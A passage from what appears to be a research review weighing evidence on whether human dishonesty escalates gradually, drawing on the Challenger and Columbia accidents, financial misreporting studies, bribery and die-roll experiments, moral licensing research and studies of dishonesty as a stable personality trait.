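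Vaughan also explains why nobody stopped the drift. Engineers and managers regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of engineering. The review process also removed much of the detail that might have worried senior people. Reviewers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packages of charts, but those at the top saw only two pages and discussed them for ten minutes.

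These engineers were not cheating, because they recorded their decisions openly and believed the boosters were safe to fly. Participants in the penny-jar experiment knew they were lying. The Challenger history is therefore poor evidence that guilt fades or excuses get easier to make, but better evidence that people can lose track of a standard when they judge each step against the previous one. The same thing could happen to an employee who checks this month's expense claim against last month's instead of against the receipts.

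Even at NASA, the final decision to launch Challenger was not a small step. The forecast was colder than for any previous flight, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, recommended against launching, a first for the company. Four Thiokol managers then left the engineers out of the final decision and reversed the recommendation. Years of accepting damage to the boosters help explain why the engineers' warning was not persuasive enough. Vaughan also attributes the reversal to deference to the hierarchy and to inconsistencies in the charts the engineers had prepared in a hurry.

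NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's concept to both accidents. Foam had come off one part of the tank on 10% of the flights with visible evidence, and NASA had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem.

### When one misstatement requires a larger one

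In company accounts, a small violation can make a larger one necessary to conceal it. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) describes an executive who expects good results and slightly overstates profit. This first misstatement may be an honest but optimistic judgement, or it may be deliberate if the executive expects future profits to cover it or thinks nobody will notice. If the good results don't arrive, the executive must either admit the overstatement or make a bigger one.

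Suppose investors expect a company to make a profit of $10 million a quarter, but it makes only $9 million. In the first quarter, the finance director fills the gap by counting $1 million of the second quarter's profit. That leaves $8 million for the second quarter, so the director has to count $2 million from the third. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Profit earned | Already counted in the previous quarter | Borrowed from the next quarter | Profit reported |
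|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If *M*ₜ is the amount borrowed in quarter *t*, *T*ₜ the profit investors expect and *E*ₜ the profit the company earns, then

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + (*T*ₜ − *E*ₜ)

The company falls short by the same $1 million every quarter, yet the amount borrowed grows from $1 million to $4 million over the year. Reporting honestly also becomes harder. A director who refused to borrow in the first quarter would report $9 million, but one who stopped in the fourth would report only $6 million. An optimistic director expects a better quarter to make up the shortfall. If the company had earned $11 million in the second quarter, for example, the director could have repaid the first $1 million and reported $10 million without borrowing again.

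The same willingness to hide a shortfall produces all four misstatements, so the director's character does not have to change. This is still state dependence in Heckman's sense, because the first misstatement changes the constraints that the director faces later. A weakening conscience is a different explanation, and it makes a different prediction about a director who moves to a company with clean accounts. The director would take a weakened conscience to the new job, but would leave the hidden debt behind and, if the debt were the only cause, would have no reason to start with a $4 million misstatement.

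Schrand and Zechman tested their account on 49 companies that had faced enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They classed 13 cases as fraud because the SEC named personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up illegal gains. They called the other 36 misreporting. In 26 of these, the main motive was to meet a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast.

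Among the misreporting companies, the median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% from the second to the third. The fraud cases showed no such rise, although Schrand and Zechman also remark that these companies continued and even increased their false reporting after business improved. Their 2011 summary with the same title lists Adelphia, Enron, HealthSouth and Tyco among the frauds. So some of the best-known corporate scandals belong to the group with the weakest evidence for escalation, though a figure for the whole group cannot show what happened at any one company.

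The growth in the misreporting cases may not come entirely from covering earlier misstatements. In the four-quarter example, the amount borrowed grows, but reported profit exceeds true profit by the same $1 million each quarter. Schrand and Zechman calculated true profit by subtracting the amount a company later corrected, so the misstatements they measured seem to correspond to this yearly excess. The excess grows only if true profit falls further or the target rises. They report that performance kept declining, so worsening business could explain much of the growth. Few cases lasted into a third year, which makes the 26% figure especially uncertain.

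Schrand and Zechman also compared the misreporting companies with others of similar size in the same industries. In the first year of misstatement, true profit fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at the others. Because the declines were similar, they infer that the misreporting executives had been more optimistic, not just unluckier. But executives who were more willing to lie would have produced the same pattern.

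Schrand and Zechman's direct evidence of overconfidence is mixed. The misreporting companies were hiring while their results got worse, which suggests that the executives expected a recovery. The executives also had less performance-related pay, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence. But they did not generally differ from executives at the comparison companies in education or gender, the study's more objective indicators of overconfidence. In two larger samples, signs of overconfidence were associated with a higher chance of SEC action. The later misstatements needed to conceal the first one would be the same whether it came from optimism or dishonesty.

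### An experiment with leftover mugs

If small violations also weaken people's respect for rules, they should lead to larger ones even when there is nothing to cover up. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 65 Dutch financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and 69 executive MBA students. Participants imagined they were the controller of a large division and made two year-end decisions.

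One decision involved a minor rule. The chief financial officer (CFO) wanted cheap gifts for the staff, and the company had leftover mugs and polo shirts with its logo. Company policy did not allow employees to have marketing items, but the company was likely to recycle these or give them to charity anyway. The other, more serious decision concerned the warranty expense for a new product. The division had made $42 million before that expense and needed $40.5 million to reach its profit target. It would just reach the target with an expense of $1.5 million but miss it with $2 million.

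The researchers randomised which decision came first and varied the CFO's manner. The kind CFO praised employees and did not push hard to meet profit forecasts, while the harsh one yelled at people and pushed very aggressively. To discourage participants from just giving the respectable answer, the researchers asked them what other controllers would record in the same situation. Participants answered on a scale from −3 ($1.5 million or less) to +3 ($2 million or more), so a lower number meant more misreporting.

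The main analysis covered only the 94 people who chose to break the gift rule. Their average answers were:

| | Gift decision first | Warranty decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Kind CFO | −1.11 | −0.78 |
| Harsh CFO | 0.67 | −0.92 |

Under the kind CFO, breaking the minor rule first made no reliable difference to expected misreporting (p = 0.418). Under the harsh CFO, people who had already broken the rule expected less misreporting (p = 0.002), which is the opposite of a slippery slope.

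Rose and colleagues suggest that a harsh CFO makes people more alert to the harm of misreporting after they have broken a minor rule. Their evidence is that, in the group with the harsh CFO and the gift decision first, people who saw a low warranty figure as more harmful expected controllers to record a higher one. But this group had only 24 people, and the pattern doesn't show that the harsh CFO made anyone see more harm. Participants also answered the question about harm after making their decisions, so they may have been justifying those decisions.

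Analysing only the people who broke the gift rule creates a further problem. For those who faced the warranty decision first, that decision could have affected whether they then gave away the mugs. Some might have felt freer to break another rule, and others might have wanted to make up for what they had just done. The two groups of rule-breakers may therefore differ in more than the order of their decisions, despite the random assignment. Comparing everyone assigned to each order would avoid this.

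The minor violation was also very mild. People who gave the gifts rated giving them as quite harmless, at 5.79 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.08 among those who didn't. Rose and colleagues see this difference as consistent with moral numbing, but acknowledge that people who care less about rules may simply be more likely to break them. They chose a violation unrelated to the accounts so that participants would not misreport merely to stay consistent with an earlier misstatement. The result is therefore evidence against the broad idea that breaking any rule makes people readier to break others. It is much weaker evidence about whether small accounting tricks lead to larger ones.

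In a second experiment, about 80 senior auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms read that the controller had recorded an expense of $1.5 million. Some were told that the controller had given away the mugs and shirts, and others that the controller had decided not to. The auditors rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 7, and the two groups' averages were almost the same, at 4.66 and 4.59. The CFO's manner made a much bigger difference. Ratings averaged about 5.2 when the CFO was harsh and 4.0 when the CFO was kind.

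Rose and colleagues think the auditors were right to ignore the gifts, since breaking the gift rule had not led executives to misreport more. The experiment had too few auditors to rule out a real difference of half a point, but a large reaction is unlikely. The auditors saw only one violation, so the experiment does not test Gino and Bazerman's (2009) finding that observers tolerate misconduct more when it grows gradually.

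### Counting only the scandals

People who study scandals often find small violations at the beginning. In a teaching video for the University of Texas at Austin, Robert Prentice says that most multi-million-dollar financial frauds began with people fudging fairly small numbers. He quotes an Enron executive who recalled that after doing it again, "it didn't smell bad". Even if most large frauds did begin this way, small violations may rarely lead to large ones.

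Suppose that 800 of 1,000 companies slightly misstate their figures and the other 200 never do, and that 2.5% of each group later has a major scandal. That makes 20 scandals in the first group and five in the second. A researcher who studied only those 25 companies would find that 80% began with small misstatements, although the misstatements made no difference to the risk. The study would leave out the 780 companies that misstated their figures and had no scandal.

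To find out whether small violations make scandals more likely, researchers need to compare how often scandals occur at companies that commit small violations and at companies that don't. Even a higher rate at companies with small violations wouldn't prove causation, because dishonest managers may be more likely to commit both small and large violations.

Schrand and Zechman's 49 cases have the same limitation, because all led to SEC action. A company that overstated its profit once, had a good year and quietly corrected the accounts would probably never appear in such a sample. Misstatements that keep growing are also easier to notice than ones that stay small, so cases that reach the SEC probably show more escalation than misstatements in general. The comparison companies don't solve this problem, because Schrand and Zechman chose them for having no SEC action against them and did not measure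 any small misstatements they might have made.

Interviews with offenders have this weakness too. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Free and Murphy in which prison inmates described white-collar crimes that had started small and grown. They also cite Suh and colleagues, who interviewed senior financial executives indicted for accounting fraud and found that most had difficulty saying exactly when their misreporting began. These accounts may be accurate, but the studies did not interview people who fudged a number once and stopped. Offenders may also prefer to say they drifted into fraud because it makes them look better than saying they chose it.

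The Challenger investigation shows how knowing the outcome can mislead people. The commission looked only at the engineering charts for the boosters, where one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk". Vaughan found the same phrase in the charts for other parts of the shuttle throughout the programme. NASA had also put more than 700 parts in the same official category as the boosters for the seriousness of a failure. Engineers had accepted problems all over the shuttle, but only O-ring erosion and foam loss led to the death of a crew.

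For comparison, Vaughan later studied US air traffic control, which had mostly stayed safe despite also having too little money and constant time pressure. Controllers regularly adapted standard national procedures to their local airspace, and Vaughan credits this improvisation with helping to keep the system safe. If two planes had collided, investigators might well have called the same habit the first step towards the accident.

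## Evidence that serious cheating can start abruptly or stop itself

In a bribery game in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), more people gave a large bribe when it was the first one available than when a smaller bribe came before it. Researchers who start from known scandals cannot tell how many people would have acted corruptly at the first good opportunity, without smaller violations beforehand. An experiment can measure this by giving people that opportunity.

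### A bribery game with one step or two

The game comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Who Doesn't?* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2015). Each participant plays the head of a construction company that competes with one rival for a public contract. In each of the auction's five rounds, both companies can bid up to $50,000, and the higher bidder wins a contract worth $120,000. If the bids are equal, the companies split the contract and get $60,000 each.

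When the rival bids the full $50,000, a company that bids less loses the contract and keeps at most its own $50,000. So two sensible companies will always bid the maximum and tie. A bribe is profitable because it persuades the official to break ties in the briber's favour.

A company can bribe the official with an invitation to a company banquet, which wins it half of the later ties, or with a private vacation, which wins it all of them. Before subtracting the cost of the bribe, a company that always bids the maximum can expect $60,000 a round if it stays honest, $90,000 after the banquet and $120,000 after the vacation.

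In the first of the four 2017 studies, 86 students played against a computer, which also played the official. The gradual group could give the banquet and later add the vacation, while the abrupt group could give only the vacation. Both routes to the full advantage cost the same in total. Jacobs quotes the main result in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*: the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt group. Odds are the number of people who bribed divided by the number who didn't, so the percentages differ by a smaller factor. If 25% of the gradual group had given the vacation, for example, about 62% of the abrupt group would have.

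The other three studies also found more severe bribery in the abrupt arm. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that the second study added an arm in which the second bribe was less severe than the first. The third paid participants real money in proportion to their winnings, and the fourth raised the stakes and had real people play all the roles. The result therefore doesn't depend on play money or on having a computer as the victim.

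Participants in all four studies rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery or none, so they knew the vacation was not an innocent gift. Köbis and colleagues conclude that neither the payoffs nor moral evaluations can explain the gap.

The researchers suggest that people find it easier to justify one large act than two smaller ones. Someone who bribes once can still believe they are a good person who made an exception, but each further bribe threatens that belief again. *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers and a co-author, describes people telling themselves that it is a "one time thing". It adds that a golden opportunity may instead make people feel they are finally getting what they deserve, and that the cause is still unknown. The moral ratings don't identify the cause, because a person can consider bribery very wrong in general and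 still have an excuse for doing it once.

People may also have bribed more readily in this game than a manager would in an office where colleagues never bribe anyone. In an online experiment from the 2015 paper, 259 people chose whether to give the vacation. Telling them that almost nobody did so lowered the odds of bribing by a factor of 2.3, compared with telling them nothing. Telling them that almost everybody did so made no difference, probably because most people already assumed that bribery was common in the game.

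### Did the small bribe deter people or filter them out?

Figures in the 2015 paper suggest a different explanation for the gap. In its step-by-step version of the game, only students who gave the banquet could then give the vacation. Of the 66 students who played this version, 42 gave the banquet, and 22 of those also gave the vacation. In a separate study of 119 students, the vacation was the only bribe available, and the paper's test statistics imply that about 66 of them gave it.

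| | Gave the vacation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the step-by-step game | 22 of 66 | 33% |
| Those who had already given the banquet | 22 of 42 | 52% |
| Everyone offered only the vacation | about 66 of 119 | 55% |

Across the whole groups, the direct offer led to severe bribery much more often. But among people who had the chance to give the vacation, the rates were almost the same. The whole-group comparison counts the 24 students who refused the banquet as avoiding severe corruption, even though they never had the chance to give the vacation.

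The 2017 studies are better evidence than this comparison of two separate samples because they randomised people between the arms. But randomisation doesn't solve the problem if the gradual arm kept the same rule. The 2017 abstract suggests that the rule was kept, since it describes people in that arm as having "previously engaged in minor forms of corruption" when they got the severe opportunity.

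Filtering is probably not the whole explanation. If 55% of the 66 students would have given the vacation directly, about 37 people would have done so. Most of them would presumably have given the banquet too, so one would expect well over 30 of the 42 banquet-givers to go on to give the vacation, but only 22 did. Apparently, some people who stopped at the small bribe would have given the large one if it had been the only option.

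Participants who stopped after the banquet may have done so because a second bribe was harder to excuse, as Köbis and colleagues propose. But they also had less to gain from it, since the vacation was worth an extra $60,000 a round to someone who had given nothing and only $30,000 to someone who had already given the banquet. The researchers kept the total payoff and total cost of the two routes equal, but that did not make the last step equally tempting. Participants in the gradual arm could also settle for half the advantage, an option the abrupt arm lacked.

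A fairer test would offer everyone the vacation, including those who refused the banquet, and make the vacation worth the same to everyone. For instance, the banquet could bring some unrelated benefit.

None of this weakens the evidence against the necessity claim, that people must commit small transgressions before large ones. In the abrupt arms, people gave the severe bribe without first giving a smaller one in the game. Some had no doubt broken minor rules before they entered the laboratory, though. An experiment can show that people don't need to give a small bribe immediately before a large one, but not that they have never done anything that prepared them for it.

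### Why the bribery game and the puzzles disagree

Welsh and colleagues found more cheating when the temptation rose in steps, and Köbis and colleagues found less. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. The last row of the table describes the 2015 rules for the bribery game.

| | Puzzles (Welsh and colleagues) | Bribery game (Köbis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
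| Dishonest act | Overstating one's own score | Paying for an official's favour |
| Steps | $0.25, $1.00, then $2.50 per puzzle | Half of ties, then all ties |
| Chances to cheat | Three rounds with several puzzles each | At most two bribes in five auction rounds |
| Other people involved | None apart from the experimenters | A rival who loses money and an official who takes the bribe |
| After refusing the small act | The larger temptation still comes | The larger temptation never comes |

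The last difference alone could reverse the result. Students who reported the 25-cent puzzles honestly still faced the $2.50 round, and any cheating there counted towards the gradual arm's total, but players who refused the banquet could not add to the gradual arm's count of severe bribes.

In Welsh and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the final temptation was also the same in both arms, so the experiment measured whether earlier steps make people cheat more when they face the same temptation. In Köbis and colleagues' bribery game, the first step used up half of the available gain, so the game measured whether more people reach a corrupt outcome by one act or by two. Because the two experiments measured different things, their results can differ without either being wrong.

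The kind of act may also matter. A student can claim one extra puzzle and half believe it was a counting mistake, then claim two in the next round. Paying for an official's vacation can't be mistaken for an accident, so a person must knowingly decide to do something improper each time. Gradual steps might make cheating easier when people can excuse each step as a mistake and harder when each step is clearly improper, but neither team compared the two kinds of act directly.

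Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be especially reluctant to act corruptly again when decisions come in rapid succession. That is plausible for the bribery game, but it doesn't explain why the bribery and puzzle results differ, because the puzzle rounds also followed each other within one session.

The presence of a victim doesn't explain the difference very well either. Lies in the penny-jar experiment grew even when they cost the partner money, and Köbis and colleagues found the same gap whether the rival was a computer or a person. The need for a willing accomplice could still matter, because a briber has to approach the official again, while puzzle-solvers can cheat a little more without anyone noticing.

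### Lying that levelled off or fell

The two teams disagree about what happens when the temptation changes size, but other researchers have kept the temptation the same and found that lying doesn't always grow with repetition. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) ran three experiments in which people did the private die-roll task many times while holding strings of letters in memory. The experiments mainly tested whether lying takes mental effort, and in the first two, people lied less when they had more letters to remember. Because each person made so many reports, the researchers could also look for changes over time.

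In the first experiment, 40 people each reported 90 die rolls. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so the excess fell by more than a third. The drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052). Participants also got better at the memory task, which should have left them more mental capacity for lying, so the researchers doubted that tiredness or overload explained the trend.

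They suspected the payment method, because their participants expected to be paid for every roll if they remembered the letter correctly, while Garrett and colleagues had paid for one randomly chosen trial. People whose winnings add up might grow used to the money and lose interest in lying for more. The second experiment therefore tested 46 people under both payment methods. The researchers predicted in advance that lying would decline when every roll was paid and stay stable when only one was.

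Neither payment method produced a reliable change over time. Under both methods, average reports rose slightly from the first block of 45 rolls to the second and mostly fell slightly within blocks. Reis and colleagues suggest that people's interest in money briefly revived when they learned their winnings between blocks, but these changes were small enough to be chance. A third experiment, in which 66 people first earned a bonus and then tried to avoid losing it, showed no change over time either.

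These experiments are evidence against a strong, general tendency to escalate, but weaker evidence against a slight one. Die rolls are noisy, and people lied so little in the second experiment that their reports were reliably above the 3.5 expected from honest reports only when they had the fewest letters to remember. The memory task might also have suppressed an increase in lying.

Wu and colleagues found that the payment method mattered, then tested whether people stop lying once they feel they have earned enough. Their students recorded die rolls on paper, unaware that the computer had stored the result that counted, so the researchers could identify each lie. All students earned money for each of 20 rounds. In one study, half of the 130 students also received a basic payment of 8 yuan. They lied 1.51 times on average, compared with 3.43 times for those without it. In the next study, each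 of 128 students named an ideal payment in advance and received either 10% or 60% of it as basic pay. Those who received 10% lied 3.86 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who received 60%.

These differences in the amount of lying are large, but the evidence about how lying grew is less certain. Wu and colleagues report that lying rose steadily among the worse-paid students, while among the better-paid it rose and then fell. However, they forced their fitted curves to start from zero lying before the first round, so the curves had to rise at first whether or not behaviour changed. In the 130-student study, their main analysis of individual students found no reliable difference between the groups in how lying changed across the 20 rounds (p = 0.486), though a further analysis of every fifth round did find one. The 128-student study found a difference across all 20 rounds.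 Satisfied people probably lie less, and they may also be less likely to escalate.

### Cheating at the last chance

People may also hold back for most of a task and cheat when they think it is about to end. Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015), in *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, analysed more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat, faced by over 2,500 people. In three experiments, participants could lie about a private coin flip to earn money. In a fourth, they could charge for more work than they had done.

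The odds of cheating were almost three times as high at the end of a series as earlier in it. For instance, if 10% of people cheated on a typical earlier flip, about 25% would cheat on the last one.

A slippery slope could also make cheating most common at the end, so the researchers varied how many opportunities people expected while keeping the actual number the same. At the seventh flip, a person expecting seven flips and a person expecting ten have had the same number of chances to cheat, but only the first thinks there will be no more. If only past opportunities mattered, they should be equally likely to cheat. In the experiments, people cheated more often and to a greater extent when they believed it was their last chance.

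Effron and colleagues attribute this to anticipated regret. People who pass up an early chance can always cheat later, but those who pass up the last one may regret the lost money. The researchers' statistical analyses supported this explanation, but not the idea that repeated opportunities had worn down people's moral standards, exhausted their self-control or made them feel they had earned the right to cheat. The researchers randomised the number of chances people expected, not how much regret they anticipated, so the evidence for the timing effect is stronger than the evidence that regret causes it.

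In any study that compares the start of a short task with its end, this effect will look like escalation, even if people cheat more only because they have noticed that the task is almost over. Comparisons between gradual and abrupt arms avoid the problem when participants in both arms know equally well which round is the last. The effect is also unlikely to explain the penny-jar results, since each block had 60 trials and Effron and colleagues' data suggest that it may be limited to series of fewer than 20.

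Anticipated regret might also help explain the bribery game. A player in the abrupt arm who refuses to give the vacation gives up the only bribe available and may regret it in every later round. A player who has already given the banquet has less to regret, because half the ties are secure. On this explanation, players may bribe because they dislike leaving with nothing, and need not be keeping track of how much they have already cheated.

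### Making up for a bad act

In the accounts so far, people stop cheating because they have enough money or expect a better time to cheat. Theories of moral balance propose that having cheated can itself lead people to stop. In the psychologist Mordecai Nisan's version, as Wu and colleagues describe it, people accept some wrongdoing from themselves but try to stay near a personal balance point, where they are neither saints nor great sinners.

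Two effects could keep them there. Moral compensation means that people who have done something wrong behave better afterwards to make up for it, so it predicts less cheating after a transgression, the opposite of a slippery slope. Moral licensing means that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Because it begins with a good act, it makes no direct prediction about what follows a transgression. The two could combine into a cycle in which a person cheats, makes amends and then feels entitled to cheat again.

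Licensing also predicts that someone who refuses a small temptation may give in to a larger one. The 2015 version of the bribery game could not have detected this, because it never offered the vacation to people who had refused the banquet.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, distinguish two ways licensing might work. Moral credits are like a bank balance that good deeds add to and bad deeds use up, so one transgression would leave less credit for the next. Moral credentials instead change how an act looks. A manager with a record of hiring women, for example, may feel that preferring a man for one job won't seem sexist. Credentials should help most with ambiguous acts, so they do little to make faking a die roll look acceptable.

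Compensation is easy to miss in data that combine different people. Let *c*ₜ be 1 if a person cheats in round *t* and 0 if not. The chance that the person cheats in the next round can be written as

*P*(*c*ₜ₊₁ = 1) = *a* + *b·c*ₜ

where *a* is the person's chance of cheating after an honest round and *b* is the effect of having just cheated. A slippery slope makes *b* positive and compensation makes it negative.

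Suppose that half of a group cheats 10% of the time after an honest round and 5% of the time after cheating. The other half cheats 80% of the time after an honest round and 70% of the time after cheating. Everyone compensates by cheating less often after a cheat than after an honest round. Yet once the overall cheating rates settle, about 62% of the people who cheated in one round will cheat in the next, compared with about 26% of those who were honest. Most of the people who cheated in the previous round belong to the more dishonest half, so the group as a whole seems to show a slippery slope.

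Researchers have tested licensing thoroughly, and it has not held up well. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. When other people could see what participants did, those who had first done a good act behaved worse than the control group by 0.65 standard deviations. When nobody could see, the difference was 0.13. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the estimates to 0.51 with observers and −0.01 without.

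The experiments that differed in whether anyone was watching also differed in other ways, so observation may not have caused the gap. If it did, people license themselves mainly because they have built up a good reputation with others. Licensing should then have almost no effect in most cheating experiments, which tell participants that nobody will see what they do.

Xiao and colleagues repeated one of the founding experiments on moral credentials with 932 Americans online. In the original, people who first chose between job candidates who included an outstanding woman or black man were then more willing to favour a man or a white person for another job. In the replication, the effect was close to zero when the second choice concerned ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, depending on which participants the analysis included). When it concerned gender, the effect went in the opposite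 direction (−0.50 to −0.38). Xiao and colleagues also cite failed replications by other teams. In one of these, by Urban and colleagues, people were no more likely to cheat after buying environmentally friendly products, contrary to a well-known earlier finding.

These failures don't show whether compensation is real, because a test of compensation has to begin with a bad act and compare what follows with a neutral starting point. The experiments that Rotella and colleagues combined all manipulated a good act, whether performed, intended or remembered, and Xiao and colleagues also began with one. Some of the licensing experiments compared a good act with a bad one, but a difference between those groups could mean that the first group felt licensed, that the second was making amends, or both.

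## Evidence that some people are steadily more dishonest than others

Lasting differences between people can make small cheating appear to lead to larger cheating in a group, even if nobody in it is becoming more dishonest. How often this misleads researchers depends on how much people differ and how long the differences last. According to the stable-disposition view, the differences are large and lasting. This view is the human counterpart of the prior-driven account of AI models.

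### Why schoolchildren looked inconsistent

The best-known evidence against the view that dishonesty is a stable trait comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928). Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classroom tests, homework, party games and athletic contests. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different one. Correlations between different kinds of test averaged a little over 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

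Later psychologists objected that a single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of what the child knows. Whether a child cheats on a given morning also depends on mood, luck and where the teacher is standing. These influences tend to cancel out when researchers add up many tests. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the totals from two separate sets of *n* tests correlate at

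*R*ₙ = *n·r* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

If *r* is 0.2, totals from two sets of five tests correlate at 0.56, from two sets of ten at 0.71, and from two sets of twenty at 0.83. The formula assumes that all the tests are equally closely related, which is never quite true of real tests. Still, weak correlations between single acts are compatible with large and stable differences in how often people cheat overall.

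Adding up tests helps much less in predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, a child's total over twenty tests would correlate with cheating on the next test at only about 0.41, and no number of earlier tests could raise the correlation above 0.45, the square root of 0.2. A teacher who had seen all twenty results could predict fairly accurately which children would cheat most over the next twenty tests, but would often be wrong about who would cheat on the next one. Hartshorne and May were asking mainly about single situations and their critics about long-run averages, so they could both be right.

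A stable total may reflect something other than honesty, though. Weaker pupils have more to gain from copying on every test, so they might cheat more throughout their schooling even if they care just as much about the rules.

In many modern experiments, luck hides consistency even more effectively. Suppose that a quarter of people always lie when they report a private coin toss and the rest never do. Everyone is perfectly consistent, but half of the honest people also report a win, simply because they won. If a share *d* of people always lies and an honest person wins with probability *p*, two reports from the same person correlate at

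*d*(1 − *p*) / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*)

which here comes to 0.125/0.625, or 0.2. A researcher who took this figure at face value would conclude that dishonesty depends almost entirely on the situation, when in this example it depends entirely on the person.

### The same people up to three years later

In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2025), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues tested consistency in a way that avoids much of this trouble. They measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people three times, with up to three years between measurements, and developed a new statistical model to estimate how consistent they were. In one game, described in VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, participants wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen and said whether the two matched. An honest participant would say yes about one time in eight. The other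 tasks were a coin toss and a lottery. The researchers varied the reward, which could be money or an escape from tedious work.

People who lied in one task were likely to lie in the others. The abstract in the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) reports strong consistency "in most cases". Where it appeared, this consistency held across changes in the task and in the kind and size of reward. A passing mood could not produce this over several months or years. An early lie might have made the later ones easier, but the effect of one false answer about a number would then have had to last a remarkably long time.

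The result conflicts with Hartshorne and May less than it may seem to, because they compared less similar acts. Copying an answer in class and exaggerating the number of pull-ups in a gym bring different rewards and have different people watching, while lying about a coin toss and lying about a secret number are nearly the same act. Isabel Thielmann, who led the recent study, says in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025) that earlier research found little consistency because it compared very different situations. She also warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. VICE described dishonesty as a part of personality "that never goes away", which a three-year study cannot establish.

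### What a personality questionnaire predicts

If some people are steadily more dishonest than others, a questionnaire might identify them before they have a chance to cheat. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) tested this by reanalysing the raw data from 16 studies, with 5,002 reports from 4,855 people. Participants had answered questions measuring the personality trait Honesty-Humility. They had also tossed a coin or rolled a die in private, usually for a prize of €5, and then reported whether they had won.

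The researchers accounted for people who had won honestly and let each person's probability of lying depend on their personality questionnaire score. Earlier analyses had often ignored the honest winners, so they underestimated the link between personality and lying.

About 26% of people were prepared to lie (plausible range 19% to 34%). People who scored one standard deviation higher on Honesty-Humility had roughly half the odds of lying (odds ratio 0.53, 95% credibility interval 0.47 to 0.60). The estimated chance of lying was 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the average score and 14.8% for people one standard deviation above it.

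This is a strong relationship by the standards of personality research, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Most people with fairly low scores were honest. If the scores follow a bell curve, Heck and colleagues' estimates also imply that about a third of people willing to lie have above-average Honesty-Humility. An employer who hired only people with above-average scores would lower the rate of lying from roughly 26% to 17% if applicants answered the questionnaire as frankly as the participants did, but they probably wouldn't with a job at stake.

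The finding does not rest only on questions about dishonesty, which would make it circular. The questionnaire does ask, for example, whether people would steal a million dollars if they could be sure of getting away with it, and unsurprisingly those who say yes also lie about a die. But the questions about modesty predicted lying roughly as well as those about fairness, with odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.63, although each set contained only two or three items. Nor were people merely trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, since the relationship was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task.

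Emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety, made no difference to lying, alone or in combination with Honesty-Humility. Heck and colleagues had expected anxious people to hold back even if they were otherwise willing to lie. They didn't, which suggests that fear of detection plays little part when people report a private coin toss once. That fear may matter more in a long task such as the penny jar.

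Heck and colleagues found no difference in lying between men and women, but the odds of lying fell by about 14% for every ten years of age. The relationship between Honesty-Humility and lying barely changed when they took age and sex into account.

At least one of the researchers had co-authored 13 of the 16 studies, so the reanalysis is not an independent check on their earlier work. But they included unpublished data, which reduces the risk that only successful studies entered the analysis. Almost all participants reported only once, so the data show who is more likely to lie but not whether anyone lies more over time.

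Some experiments have found no relationship between personality and cheating. In *How often do you cheat?*, some participants were honest in every task and others dishonest in every task, yet honest and dishonest participants did not differ in Honesty-Humility. The researchers suggest that people may have given socially desirable answers to the questionnaire. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* also found no difference between cheaters and fair players, in an experiment where 75% of participants cheated. It explains this result by saying that the situation was strong enough to outweigh personality.

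More recently, *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) tested whether other traits predict dishonesty better. It used two tasks with real rewards and a sample of 1,916, presumably the same people as in the three-year study. The traits included Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which psychologists call the dark tetrad. All four correlated with dishonesty, but almost entirely because of what they have in common, according to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024). Several measures of agreeableness also predicted dishonesty, but none added anything to what Honesty-Humility already predicted.

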